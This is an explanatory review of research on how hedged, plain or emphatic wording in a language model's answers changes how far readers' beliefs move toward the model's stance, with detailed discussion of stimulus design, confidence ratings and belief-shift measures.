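# How the confidence of a language model's wording moves users toward or against its stance

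## Expressed confidence as a cue: terms and expectations

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions in ordinary sentences, which usually suggest how sure their source is. The same content can sound hesitant, matter-of-fact or insistent. Psychologists have studied how this difference affects listeners when the source is a person, such as a witness or a financial adviser. Researchers are now studying how the wording of a model's answer changes what the reader believes.

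Take the question of where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place. A model might reply in any of these ways:

- "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil."
- "It was Rio de Janeiro, Brazil."
- "It was, without a doubt, Rio de Janeiro, Brazil."

The hesitant version is a sample answer, with its citation of an encyclopedia removed, from an experiment with three levels of confidence in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025). If a reader is fairly sure that the 2016 Games were in London, common sense suggests that the insistent reply would move them furthest toward Rio. Research on human advisers mostly supports this, though with exceptions that are important here.

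All three replies take the same stance, which is the side an answer takes on a claim (true or false, agree or disagree). They differ in expressed confidence, which is how sure an answer sounds, regardless of how likely the model is to be right. A hedge is a word or phrase that signals doubt ("might", "I'm not sure"), and a certainty marker signals strong conviction ("clearly", "without a doubt"). A hedged answer contains hedges, an emphatic answer contains certainty markers, and a plain answer contains neither.

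These labels order answers by how confident they sound, and they do not correspond closely to probabilities. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews the linguistics of doubt and cites studies in which people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Speakers also choose their wording for reasons that have little to do with probability, such as hedging to be polite to a boss or adding "I am sure" to win an argument.

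Reliance means accepting the model's answer or acting on it. It is a coarser measure than change in belief. If the model disagrees with the answer "London", a reader who goes from 90% to 60% sure of it has moved a long way toward the model's stance but will still write down "London".

Calibration is the match between confidence and the actual rate of being right. In the usual formal version, a model attaches a confidence p to each answer, and it is well calibrated if, for every value of p,

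P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p.

If a model is well calibrated, about 45 in 100 of the answers it gives with confidence 0.45 should be correct. Calibration is a property of many answers, so chatbot users can't judge it from a single answer, which is often all they have.

### Two senses of "overconfident"

In psychology, "overconfidence" normally describes a failure of calibration. Dorst (2020), in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence*, gives the textbook pattern, in which people are 80% confident in a set of answers but only 60% of them are true. Language models are also overconfident. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for details such as the publisher and date. ChatGPT got 67% of its answers wrong, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

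Studies of wording sometimes call an answer "overconfident" merely because it sounds very sure. Wu and colleagues use the term this way for their high-confidence messages. Their coding scheme is based on whether the text contains words such as "clearly" or "proven", regardless of accuracy. Some of their items are matters of opinion, so there is no accuracy rate for the wording to exceed.

Emphatic wording and overconfidence in the psychologist's sense, meaning confidence that exceeds accuracy, can each occur without the other. "It was, without a doubt, Rio de Janeiro" is emphatic, and the emphasis is warranted. "It was London" has no certainty marker, yet a model that regularly gives such answers and is regularly wrong is overconfident. It is clearer to call the wording emphatic and keep "overconfident" for the mismatch with accuracy. The distinction affects what an experiment can show. If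 emphatic answers persuade less than plain ones when both are true, readers cannot be reacting to errors, so the explanation must be how they interpret the wording.

### How people treat confident advisers

The best-known finding is that people favour confident advisers. In three experiments reported in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (2004), Price and Stone had college students compare two fictional financial advisers who stated how likely various stocks were to rise. One was reasonably well calibrated, and the other gave more extreme probabilities than the record justified. Students tended to prefer the extreme adviser in all three experiments. They also thought this adviser knew more, and in the third experiment they credited the adviser with more correct calls. An early account of the work, Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident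 financial advisors* (2001), mentions 24 stocks and reports that two thirds of participants would rather hire the overconfident adviser, although both had been right equally often. Price and Stone used the term "confidence heuristic" for the assumption that a more confident adviser is more knowledgeable and more often right.

A confident source can become less credible than an unsure one after a visible mistake. Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007) tested this with invented court testimony in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*. Jarrett (2007) describes the design in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*. Forty-eight students each read one of four transcripts, in which a key witness was either absolutely sure or openly unsure, and either right or wrong about the time a thief left a room. The sure witness was more credible than the unsure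 one without the error, but less credible with it. In a second experiment, 103 people judged two witnesses who contradicted each other about a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about what they themselves were doing earlier that day, and then they favoured the unsure one.

A 2008 follow-up by MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney again had participants choose between opposing witnesses to a car accident, and neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained the choices. Participants found the witness whose confidence matched the facts more credible. Tenney's 2011 dissertation, *The Social Consequences of Self Knowledge*, calls the general idea the presumption of calibration. People assume that speakers know how much they know, and so find confidence persuasive, until they have evidence against that assumption.

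Both lines of work measured mainly what people thought of the source. Whether they moved their own beliefs is a separate matter, and Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, measured the two side by side. Participants guessed people's weight from photographs, received a ten-pound range from an adviser who was on average either 95% or 30% confident, and could then revise. Persuasiveness was the share of the distance to the advice that a participant covered:

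|final estimate − initial estimate| / |advice − initial estimate|

In the first study, all 184 participants learned the true weight after each of the first five photographs. Confident advisers who had been wrong got the lowest credibility ratings, averaging 2.23, compared with 2.84 for unsure advisers who had been equally wrong. Among accurate advisers, confidence helped credibility a little (4.00 against 3.67). Advisers' influence, however, depended on their accuracy, and their confidence made no detectable difference.

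The second study (377 participants) varied whether people could find out how good the adviser was. With no feedback, confident advisers moved people much further than unsure ones (0.93 against 0.60), whether or not the advice was right. When feedback cost a lottery ticket, confident advisers again moved people more (0.77 against 0.54), and only 35% of their advisees ever paid for feedback, compared with 53% of those with an unsure adviser. The paid-feedback condition is probably the closest human parallel to ordinary chatbot use, where users aren't told whether an answer is right and checking takes effort. On this evidence, an emphatic chatbot answer should move users more and make them less likely to do the checking that would reveal an error.

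A well-known finding that experts persuade more when they admit doubt has not held up well. Karmarkar and Tormala (2010) reported three experiments in support of their incongruity hypothesis, which holds that a source draws interest, and so persuades, when its certainty does not match its standing. On this view, novices gain by sounding certain and experts by admitting doubt. The idea is attractive for language models because many users treat them as experts. Løhre, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty, expertise, and persuasion*, repeated the second experiment, in which participants read a restaurant recommendation, with 1,018 people and a plan fixed in advance. The interaction between certainty and expertise was essentially zero. Contrary to the original claim, certainty helped experts by d = 0.28 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.52), where d is the difference between group averages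 in standard deviations. The estimate for non-experts was 0.10, which was not distinguishable from zero. Across both kinds of source, certainty had a small but real advantage of 0.18.

### Certain, or just plain?

Nearly all of this work compares a sure source with an unsure one. The three Rio answers also allow a comparison between a source that insists and one that simply states the fact. In *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*, Teigen and Juanchich (2024) said they knew of no earlier attempt at this comparison. They ran nine studies with 2,784 participants and found that people often judged statements containing "certain" less trustworthy than the same statements without it.

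Their pilot study described two men in a pub giving driving distances. Alfred says that one town is 50 miles away, and Bruno says "I am certain" that another is 50 miles away. When asked who seemed more confident, 58% of participants picked Alfred. In a warm-up question, about half (163 of 318) thought that a doctor who says "The child will recover in two days" means the same as one who says "I am certain that the child will recover in two days."

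Teigen and Juanchich offer two reasons why explicitly claiming certainty might backfire. First, listeners believe plain statements by default, and nobody says "I am certain it is raining" unless someone has doubted it, so the claim suggests a dispute. Second, it makes the statement sound like a person's judgment rather than a report of fact. "It is certain" did better than "I am certain", as one would expect if sounding like a personal opinion contributes to the backfire.

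People often hear a statement about a number, such as "it is certain that Henry made four errors", as meaning "at least four", which makes it vaguer as well as less believable. That reading has no obvious counterpart for a yes-or-no fact, such as whether a city hosted the Olympics, so some findings from these studies don't apply to a chatbot's answers.

Two other studies suggest that moderate confidence can be more convincing than high confidence, at least with some audiences. Palmeira and Heath (2025), in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*, sorted people by the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people rated moderately confident forecasters above highly confident ones, except where near-certainty seemed possible, as it does for the host city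 of a past Olympics but not for next year's share prices. In *Expert witness confidence and juror personality* (2009), which varied an expert witness's confidence, the moderately confident expert was the most credible. However, "moderate" in these studies means a middling show of confidence, and a plain sentence without any confidence marker may well sound surer than that.

### Three candidate curves

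The human research gives grounds for three possible patterns in how far readers move toward a model's stance as its wording goes from hedged to plain to emphatic.

| Curve | From hedged to plain | From plain to emphatic | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | up | up | Confidence heuristic (Price and Stone); confident advisers without feedback (Sah and colleagues) |
| Plateau | up | level | Default belief in plain statements; about half of readers see no difference in meaning |
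| Peak in the middle | up | down | Lower trust in "certain" statements (Teigen and Juanchich); reflective audiences (Palmeira and Heath) |

The steady rise is the simplest extension of the confidence heuristic: if sounding surer suggests knowing more, each increase in expressed confidence should make a statement more persuasive. The plateau follows if users already fully believe a plain statement, because adding "without a doubt" then can't increase their belief. The peak in the middle, also called a non-monotonic pattern, requires that certainty markers make a statement less persuasive, by hinting at a dispute or sounding like salesmanship.

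All three curves rise from hedged to plain, so an experiment that compares only those two wordings cannot distinguish the curves, however large its sample. Neither can one that compares only hedged with emphatic. Most of the adviser studies have this limitation. Sah and colleagues' 30% and 95% advisers give two points, and a straight line, a plateau and a moderate hump can all pass through them. Distinguishing the curves requires measuring the step from plain to emphatic, whose effect may be small. If Løhre and colleagues are right that going all the way from unsure to sure has an effect of about a fifth of a standard deviation, then on a steady rise this last step has an even smaller effect, and researchers running a modest study could easily mistake the rise for a plateau.

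Tenney and her colleagues found that confidence backfires when people learn of an error. The reader who believes in London may see "without a doubt, Rio" as a confident mistake, and the hedged version as a forgivable one, without being told that the model is wrong. If readers do reason this way, the curve could rise for people with weak opinions and turn down for people with strong ones. The witness experiments did not test this, since their participants had no view of their own before the testimony.

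## Wording one answer at three levels of confidence

To tell whether users' agreement rises steadily with the confidence of a model's wording, levels off, or peaks and then falls, a researcher needs three versions of the same answer that differ only in how confident they sound. Adding a word or two to change the confidence often changes other things as well, and readers may not perceive the three levels as the researcher intended.

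### From one neutral answer to six texts

Wu and colleagues had a language model write the texts for their experiment. They varied detail as well as confidence, so each claim needed three levels of confidence at two levels of detail. They worked in this order:

1. They gave the model the claim alone and got a short, neutral answer.
2. They gave that answer back to the model with extra factual material and got a longer answer, still neutral in tone.
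3. They gave the model each neutral answer again, with phrases to work in, and got a hedged version and an emphatic version. The content and level of detail were supposed to stay the same.

They took the phrases from earlier research. The hedges included "I'm not sure", "I cannot provide a definitive answer" and "It is not clear". The certainty markers included "I am confident", "Undoubtedly" and "I can confidently say". Their coding scheme adds some shorter markers: "might", "possibly" and "could" as hedges, and "clearly", "proven" and "without a doubt" as certainty markers. These are the six conditions:

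| Detail | Confidence | Citations | Key facts | Statistics | Hedges | Certainty markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low (hedged) | 1 | 1 | 0–1 | present | absent |
| Low | Medium (plain) | 1 | 1 | 0–1 | absent | absent |
| Low | High (emphatic) | 1 | 1 | 0–1 | absent | present |
| High | Low (hedged) | 2+ | 2+ | 2+ | present | absent |
| High | Medium (plain) | 2+ | 2+ | 2+ | absent | absent |
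| High | High (emphatic) | 2+ | 2+ | 2+ | absent | present |

The 120 factual claims had six texts each, and the 120 opinion statements had twelve each because the model wrote both for and against them, for a total of 2,160 texts.

The scheme records markers only as present or absent, so an answer with one "might" counts the same as an answer with four hedges. In a detailed answer, one hedge may apply to a single fact and leave the rest sounding plain. Every hedged text also cites a source, which can look odd: the sample answer about Rio says "I believe it might be" and then cites an encyclopedia. (The figure caption labels this sample as high confidence, apparently a mix-up with the example beside it.)

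In the third step, the model rewrote answers to make them hedged or emphatic but left the plain ones unchanged. If rewriting made the texts clumsier, the plain answers would have an advantage unrelated to confidence. A replication could remove any such advantage by having the model paraphrase the plain answers too, without adding markers.

### What "medium confidence" means

In this experiment, medium-confidence answers have no confidence markers. Wu and colleagues noticed that the model's answers had no words like "might" or "possibly" by default, and they used this default style as their middle level. "It was Rio de Janeiro" is therefore a medium-confidence answer, and "It was probably Rio de Janeiro" is a hedged one. If medium confidence persuades best, that is evidence for using plain statements, not for adding "probably".

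Other researchers divide the scale differently. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), a study of models' step-by-step explanations, also uses three tones, but its neutral tone includes words such as "likely" and "suggests". In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), Tao, Yeh and colleagues had four models write sentences at five levels, from high confidence down to a refusal to answer. Of the ten high-confidence sentences in their printed example, eight have no marker, and the other two have only "exactly" or "precisely".

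| Study | A low level | A middle level | The top level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | "I'm not sure", "might" | no marker | "undoubtedly", "clearly" |
| *Critical or Compliant?* | "might", "perhaps", "seems" | "likely", "suggests" | "definitely", "without doubt" |
| Tao and colleagues | "I'd guess", "it's possible" | "likely", "I believe" | mostly no marker |

A plain sentence is the middle level of confidence in one study and the top level in another, so results for "medium" or "high" confidence can't be compared across studies without checking the actual texts.

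Models also seem to use plain sentences as a separate category. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) estimated how sure each of 13 models was when it used a given marker, counting "no hedge" as a marker. They measured this by how often the model's repeated answers to the same question did not contradict the sentence. The ranking of markers was fairly stable from task to task, but for most models it was much less stable when Liu and Cohan left out the plain sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Part of this comes from the instructions, which told models to use a marker when uncertain. Still, a researcher who asks a model to "sound moderately confident" has less control over the result than one who specifies the words.

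### Choosing the markers

Anyone wording one answer at three levels of confidence has to decide who expresses the doubt, where the marker goes, how many markers to use, and whether to use words at all. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined older psychological studies into a table that can help somewhat with these choices. It lists how sure 115 phrases sound on a scale from 0 to 1, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase.

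A hedge can be first-person ("I think it's", 0.63) or impersonal ("it seems", 0.59). The two forms sound about equally sure, but a first-person hedge presents the doubt as the model's own, while an impersonal one presents it as a feature of the evidence. This difference may affect reliance. Teigen and Juanchich found that "it is certain" did better than "I am certain". Wu and colleagues' lists mix the two forms, so their results can't separate the effects of each.

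The position of a hedge also seems to matter. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes putting the hedge within the sentence or adding it afterwards. In Duan and colleagues' table, "I think it's" before the answer scores 0.63, while "I think" after it ("It's Rio, I think") scores 0.52.

Adding more markers does not necessarily strengthen the effect. Duan and colleagues cite earlier research in which listeners tended to average several probability terms in one statement. If that holds here, "I believe it may be Rio" should fall between "believe" (0.67) and "may" (0.495), and sound surer than "may" alone. Combined certainty markers can also score lower than each one alone. "I have no doubt, I mean I'm sure it's" scores 0.81, below both "no doubt" (0.87) and "sure" (0.83). Small differences in the table, such as "absolutely certain" (0.92) scoring below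 "certain" (0.96), deserve little weight because the original studies used different scales.

Percentages convey confidence more precisely than words. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) asked ten native speakers per language to estimate the lowest and highest chance of being right that a model seemed to give its own answer. For the 80 English answers, the average range was 39% to 61%, so a typical wording left about 23 points of room for interpretation. "I am 70% sure" leaves much less. But a percentage always states a level of confidence, so it has no equivalent of the plain answer, which states none. An experiment with 60%, 80% and 99% could show whether higher numbers persuade more, but not whether insisting on a fact persuades more than stating it.

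### Side effects of adding markers

The answers below are invented, using markers from Wu and colleagues' lists, to show what else can change along with the tone.

| Answer | Words | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| "It was Rio de Janeiro, Brazil." | 6 | (starting point) |
| "It was possibly Rio de Janeiro, Brazil." | 7 | almost none |
| "I'm not sure, but it might have been Rio de Janeiro, Brazil." | 12 | twice as long; gentler towards a reader who said London |
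| "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but Rio de Janeiro, Brazil, is one possibility." | 14 | stance unclear; close to a refusal |
| "It was undoubtedly Rio de Janeiro, Brazil." | 7 | almost none |
| "The proven answer is Rio de Janeiro, Brazil." | 8 | claims that proof exists |

Length alone can affect users' confidence. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which longer explanations raised users' confidence in a model whether or not it was accurate. The added length of a hedge might therefore partly cancel the hedge's effect. *Critical or Compliant?* controls for length by swapping single words and checking that length stays the same. A plain answer can't match the others exactly because it has no word to swap, but one-word markers keep the difference small.

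A more serious problem is that hedging can obscure the AI's stance. Wu and colleagues' list of hedges includes "I cannot provide a definitive answer", yet Tao and colleagues told their raters to give a nearly identical sentence, "I'm sorry, but I can't definitively answer that", a confidence of 0 because it declines to answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), participants perceived less confidence in refusals than in any real answer, including false ones. If readers take some hedged texts as refusals, they may keep their views because they see no position to move toward, which would make hedging look less persuasive than it is. Wu and colleagues partly guarded against this by asking readers after each text which side the AI had taken.

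### Checking how sure the texts sound

To check that readers notice the intended difference in confidence, which counting markers can't establish, a researcher can show people the texts and ask how confident each one sounds. Psychologists call this a manipulation check. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), 210 participants read exchanges in which one partner placed puzzle pieces following the other's instructions. They rated hedged messages as less confident, with an average of 58.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 85.5 for generic messages and 85.7 for more detailed ones. Extra detail barely changed apparent confidence but lowered perceived correctness from 77.6 to 67.3, so a study needs to ask about confidence and correctness separately.

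Wu and colleagues report no ratings of how confident each text sounded. Besides the question about the AI's side, they asked readers how much each text had influenced them. Their paper shows that the emphatic texts contained certainty markers, but not that readers found them more confident than the plain ones.

Tao and colleagues' rating task is easy to reuse. They asked people to score how confident an answer sounds from 0 to 100, going only by word choice and tone and ignoring whether the answer is right. Their instructions also contain scored examples, such as 100 for "There's no doubt" and 60 for "I believe", and a new study should leave these out so that raters don't just copy them. Four sentences from their dataset, with five ratings each, suggest how the levels might be spaced:

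| Sentence | Type | Range of ratings | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I cannot confirm the specific day, month, and year for that performance." | near-refusal | 25–45 | 35 |
| "If I recall correctly, it might have been 26 October 2021." | hedged | 45–65 | 55 |
| "The first meeting between Luce and Graham happened in South Carolina." | plain | 70–85 | 78 |
| "I'm positive that the founding year of Pajarito, Boyacá, is 1853." | emphatic | 85–95 | 90 |

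The step from hedged to plain is about 23 points here, and the step from plain to emphatic is about 12. This is only an illustration, because it uses one sentence per level, each about a different fact. But the puzzle study also suggests that the first step is larger. If unhedged messages score 85.5, emphatic ones can gain at most 14.5 points, about half the drop caused by hedging. Duan and colleagues' table puts "not sure" at 0.42 and "confident" at 0.90, but it can't be used to compare the two steps because it has no entry for a sentence without a marker.

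Averages also hide disagreement. Tao and colleagues dropped ratings far from the average for each level and kept only 12,762 of 50,000, so their remaining scores suggest more agreement than there is among readers. Terranova and colleagues preserved more of the spread by using two sliders, one for the lowest chance and one for the highest. For 11 of their 80 English answers, the raters' ranges fell into two separate groups. In most of these, one group was a single rater, but "I guess d" and "There's a chance this is correct" divided people more evenly. The spacing between levels also varies by language. Japanese raters gave lower scores to the high-certainty answers, and Italian and Hindi raters gave higher scores to the low-certainty ones, so a translated experiment needs new ratings.

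Having a model do the rating would be cheaper, but it is probably too imprecise. When Tao and colleagues asked GPT-5 to score sentences directly, its mean squared error against human averages was 183, or a typical error of about 13.5 points. That is as large as the gap between the plain and emphatic sentences in their set of four. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* also cites evidence that a model's interpretation of a probability phrase changes with its own belief in the statement.

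Uneven spacing between the three levels of apparent confidence can change the shape of the results. If emphatic answers sound barely surer than plain ones, persuasion will seem to level off even if it rises steadily with apparent confidence. Emphatic wording could even sound less confident than plain wording, as it did to most participants in Teigen and Juanchich's pub example. If Wu and colleagues' readers also heard it that way, the confidence heuristic would explain a peak in persuasion at the plain answers, since those would sound surest. Only ratings of how confident the texts sound could distinguish this from a reaction against insistence.

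## Measuring movement toward or against the model's stance

A researcher must then measure how far each of the three wordings moves readers. Sah and colleagues could compare a guessed weight with an adviser's ten-pound range. A claim such as "The 2016 Summer Olympics took place in London" is either true or false, so readers have no such number to move toward. Wu and colleagues therefore asked readers how likely each claim was to be true, before and after they saw the model's answer, and checked whether the estimates moved toward the model's stance.

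### Two ratings around one answer

Each trial of their experiment had five steps:

1. The reader saw a claim and set a slider between 0% (certainly false) and 100% (certainly true). For opinions, the two ends meant complete disagreement and complete agreement. The slider moved in steps of 1% and skipped 50%, so every reader had to take a side.
2. The model's answer appeared. For a factual claim, it answered a related question, such as where the 2016 Games took place, and the reader had to work out what "Rio de Janeiro" meant for the claim. For an opinion, it argued for or against the statement.
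3. The reader said which side the model had taken.
4. The reader set the slider again, with the first rating still marked on it.
5. The reader rated, from 0 to 100, how much the answer had influenced the final decision.

Asking readers which side the model took helps distinguish those who rejected its answer from those who misread it. Marking their first rating lets readers who want to keep it do so without having to remember whether they chose 70 or 67. But the mark also makes it obvious that the study is about changing one's mind, which may encourage some readers to change their rating and others to stay consistent.

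### Belief switch and belief shift

The calculation starts by subtracting 50 from every rating, which puts zero at the middle of the scale. A belief x then lies between −50 and −1 or between 1 and 50. Its sign gives the reader's side, and its size, |x|, is the belief strength. Write x_i for the first belief, x_p for the second, and a for the model's stance, with a = +1 if the model supports the claim and a = −1 if it opposes it. Wu and colleagues define two measures:

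belief switch = 1 if x_p × x_i < 0, and 0 otherwise

belief shift = a × (x_p − x_i)

Beliefs on opposite sides of zero have opposite signs, so the product of the reader's initial and final beliefs is negative exactly when the reader changes sides. The belief shift is the change in the reader's belief multiplied by a, which makes it positive for movement toward the model's stance and negative for movement against it. It ranges from −100 to +100.

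Suppose a reader is 70% sure of the London claim, reads in the model's answer that the Games were in Rio, and drops to 45%. Here x_i = 20, x_p = −5 and a = −1. The product of x_i and x_p is −100, so this is a belief switch, and the shift is −1 × (−5 − 20) = +25.

Now suppose the answer in the claim is Rio. Another reader also starts at 70%, the model confirms the claim, and the reader's confidence drops to 65%. With x_i = 20, x_p = 15 and a = +1, the product is +300, so there is no switch, and the shift is 15 − 20 = −5. This reader still agrees with the model but is less sure. A study that recorded only final answers would miss the change.

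The formula for belief switch doesn't contain *a*, so it doesn't distinguish movement toward the model's stance from movement against it. A reader who goes from 55% to 45% after the model says "true" scores 1, the same as a reader who switches to the model's side. Wu and colleagues also calculate a switch rate from only the trials in which the model opposed the reader. This rate is a better measure of persuasion because any change of side in those trials is toward the model.

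### The five categories

The same shift can mean different things depending on where the reader began, so Wu and colleagues also sort trials into five categories. The ratings below are invented.

| Category | What the reader does | Ratings | Model says | Shift | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip | crosses over to the model's side | 70 → 45 | false | +25 | 1 |
| Reinforcement | starts on the model's side and becomes surer | 30 → 20 | false | +10 | 0 |
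| Weakening | stays on the other side but becomes less sure | 80 → 60 | false | +20 | 0 |
| Unchanged | keeps the same rating | 70 → 70 | either | 0 | 0 |
| Deviation | stays on the model's side but becomes less sure | 70 → 65 | true | −5 | 0 |
| Deviation | crosses away from the model's side | 55 → 45 | true | −10 | 1 |
| Deviation | starts on the other side and becomes surer | 30 → 20 | true | −10 | 0 |

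Deviation covers three reactions, and users become more opposed to the model's stance in only one of them. A researcher who wants to know whether emphatic answers provoke resistance should report the three separately.

The printed rule for reinforcement needs care. It requires an "increase", which Wu and colleagues write as x_p − x_i > 0. That works for readers who think the claim is true. The reader who goes from 30% to 20% after the model says "false" has x_p − x_i = −10, which is a decrease, even though belief strength has risen from 20 to 30. Taken literally, the rule would put this reader under "all other cases", which is deviation, despite a shift of +10. The rule for weakening has the same fault. It requires a decrease, but a reader who goes from 20% to 35% after the model says "true" has become less sure while x has gone up. Since the accompanying text describes both categories in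 terms of conviction, the "increase" and "decrease" must refer to belief strength. The following procedure gives the right category on both sides of the scale:

1. If the shift is zero, the trial is unchanged.
2. If the shift is negative, it is a deviation.
3. If the shift is positive and the reader started on the model's side (a × x_i > 0), it is reinforcement.
4. If the shift is positive and the reader started on the other side, it is a flip if the reader ended on the model's side (a × x_p > 0) and weakening if not.

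### Choosing the value of a

Every shift depends on a, the model's actual stance, which readers may misread. A reader who mistakes an opposing comment for a supporting one and moves toward support counts as deviating, despite having tried to follow the model. When Wu and colleagues scored trials by the stance that readers perceived, deviations fell from 19.3% of trials to 12.2%. The actual stance is still the better basis for the main analysis because the researcher sets it before anyone reads the text, whereas the wording could change the stance readers perceive.

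More deviation after hedged answers would not be enough to show that readers distrust a model that hedges, because some readers may be adjusting to the confidence its wording conveys. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that the Games were in Rio, and the model answers, "It may have been Rio." In Duan and colleagues' table of phrases, "may" conveys about 50% confidence. If the reader drops to 80% in response, they have moved closer to the probability that the wording suggests, but the shift is −10 and the trial counts as a deviation. This happens because the formula allows only two stances, so it treats "may have been" and "was undoubtedly" as the same stance.

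Some answers have no stance to score. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model asked to choose between two options may argue for both or recommend neither. They also note that in ordinary use people question a model over several turns, so there is no clear "before" and "after". Wu and colleagues avoided both problems by writing the answers in advance and assigning each one a side.

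### Crossings, ceilings and slider noise

If a reader's belief that a claim is true falls from 51% to 49% after the model says "false", that counts as a belief switch, even though the shift toward the model's stance is only +2. A fall from 98% to 52% is a shift of +46 but doesn't count as a switch. Switches are even less informative when the response scale has no midpoint, because people with no idea about a claim must still pick a side, and a later change of side may mean very little.

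One response is to ask how often people would switch by chance. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer two-option reasoning questions, rate their confidence and then discuss some of the questions with a model that argued for an assigned answer. If c is a student's initial confidence, from 0 to 1, the assumed chance of switching is

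(1 − c) / 2.

How often a student would switch answers by chance depends on how sure the student is, from 0% for one who is certain to 50% for one who is guessing. In the first experiment, the model always disagreed with the student on the last question, which was one of those the student had been least sure about. Students adopted the model's answer to that question 79% of the time. The chance baseline averaged 40%, so the excess over chance was 39 percentage points, about half the raw figure.

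On Wu and colleagues' slider, the equivalent of c is |x_i| / 50, so a reader at 51% would have a 49% chance of switching and a reader at 70% would have a 30% chance. These figures are probably too high for their study, because the formula treats the second answer as a fresh guess and the study's readers could see their first answer. Switches near the midpoint are still weak evidence.

Readers who already agree with the model have little room to move further toward it. The largest possible shift toward the model is 50 − a × x_i. If the model answers "true", a reader at 90% can move at most 10 points toward it, while a reader at 10% can move 90. This partly explains why, in Wu and colleagues' analysis, readers who thought the model agreed with them shifted about 25 points less than those who thought it disagreed.

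If plain answers already take most agreeing readers to 100%, the limit can also make the effect of a more emphatic tone falsely appear to level off. The limit alone can't make emphatic answers do worse than plain ones. Choosing claims that few people feel sure about helps, as does separately analysing readers who initially disagree with the model.

Imprecise use of the slider matters most for the categories. A trial counts as unchanged only if the two ratings are identical, so a reader who means to keep a rating but lands one point away is recorded as having changed it. In the middle of the scale, about half of these slips will count as deviation. When the reader is 100% sure and the model agrees, all of them will, because the slider can only go down. The average shift is less affected because slips in opposite directions mostly cancel out. Researchers can decide in advance to count movements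 of, say, one or two points as unchanged, then check whether the results depend on that threshold.

### Re-rating without an answer

People sometimes revise a rating just because someone asks them twice. They may remember something, think harder or retreat from an extreme first guess. Measuring these changes requires a control group that rates each claim, sees no answer from the model and rates the claim again with the first rating still marked. Wu and colleagues showed an answer in every trial, so they have no such control group.

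Control groups are common in persuasion research. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a survey by Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), describes an experiment on propaganda in which 47% of people who read an article agreed with its main claim, compared with 24% of those who read no article. The article therefore raised agreement by about 23 percentage points, roughly half of the total agreement among its readers.

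Drift would affect Wu and colleagues' numbers differently depending on its direction. The model was always right about the factual claims, so any reader who reached the truth by thinking again also moved toward the model. If readers instead generally retreated from extreme ratings, their shifts would look like weakening when the model opposed them and like deviation when it agreed. In the opinion task, the model opposed half of the readers' initial views, so these shifts would roughly cancel in the average but inflate both categories.

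The missing control group matters less for comparisons between tones. If the tone a reader sees is randomized for each claim, drift should be about the same for hedged, plain and emphatic answers, so subtracting one tone's average from another's removes it. Drift remains in estimates for a single tone, such as how many points a plain answer moves people, and in ratios, such as "twice as persuasive".

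### What other measures miss

Other studies of AI advice mostly measure different outcomes, and the same behaviour can score differently depending on which one is used. The table shows scores for the two readers from the start of the calculation. One went from 70% to 45% when the model's answer was "false", and the other went from 70% to 65% when it was "true".

| Measure | 70 → 45, model says "false" | 70 → 65, model says "true" | Main weakness |
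|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement or compliance rate | agrees | agrees | counts people who agreed all along |
| Switch fraction | switch | no switch | misses movement within a side |
| Weight of advice, signed | 0.36 | −0.17 | needs a number for the advice |
| Weight of advice, absolute | 0.36 | 0.17 | turns deviation into advice-taking |
| Self-rated influence | whatever the reader reports | whatever the reader reports | may not match actual movement |
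| Belief shift | +25 | −5 | depends on room to move |

The agreement rate is the share of final answers that match the model's. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of reliance on AI advice. Eight used the agreement rate, often alongside the switch fraction, which is the share of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. In one condition of *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), where people received advice from several AIs that were not unanimous, the agreement rate was 0.85 but the switch fraction was 0.38. Judging by the agreement rate alone would greatly overestimate the advisers' influence.

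Persuasion studies often report a compliance rate, the share of people who choose the answer the persuader argued for. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which quiz takers chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. They complied 88.6% of the time when it argued for right answers and 45.7% when it argued for wrong ones. People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Compared with them, the model raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for right answers and lowered it by 15.1 when it argued for wrong ones. By this measure, it had slightly more influence when it argued for wrong answers, even though its compliance rate was almost twice as high for right ones.

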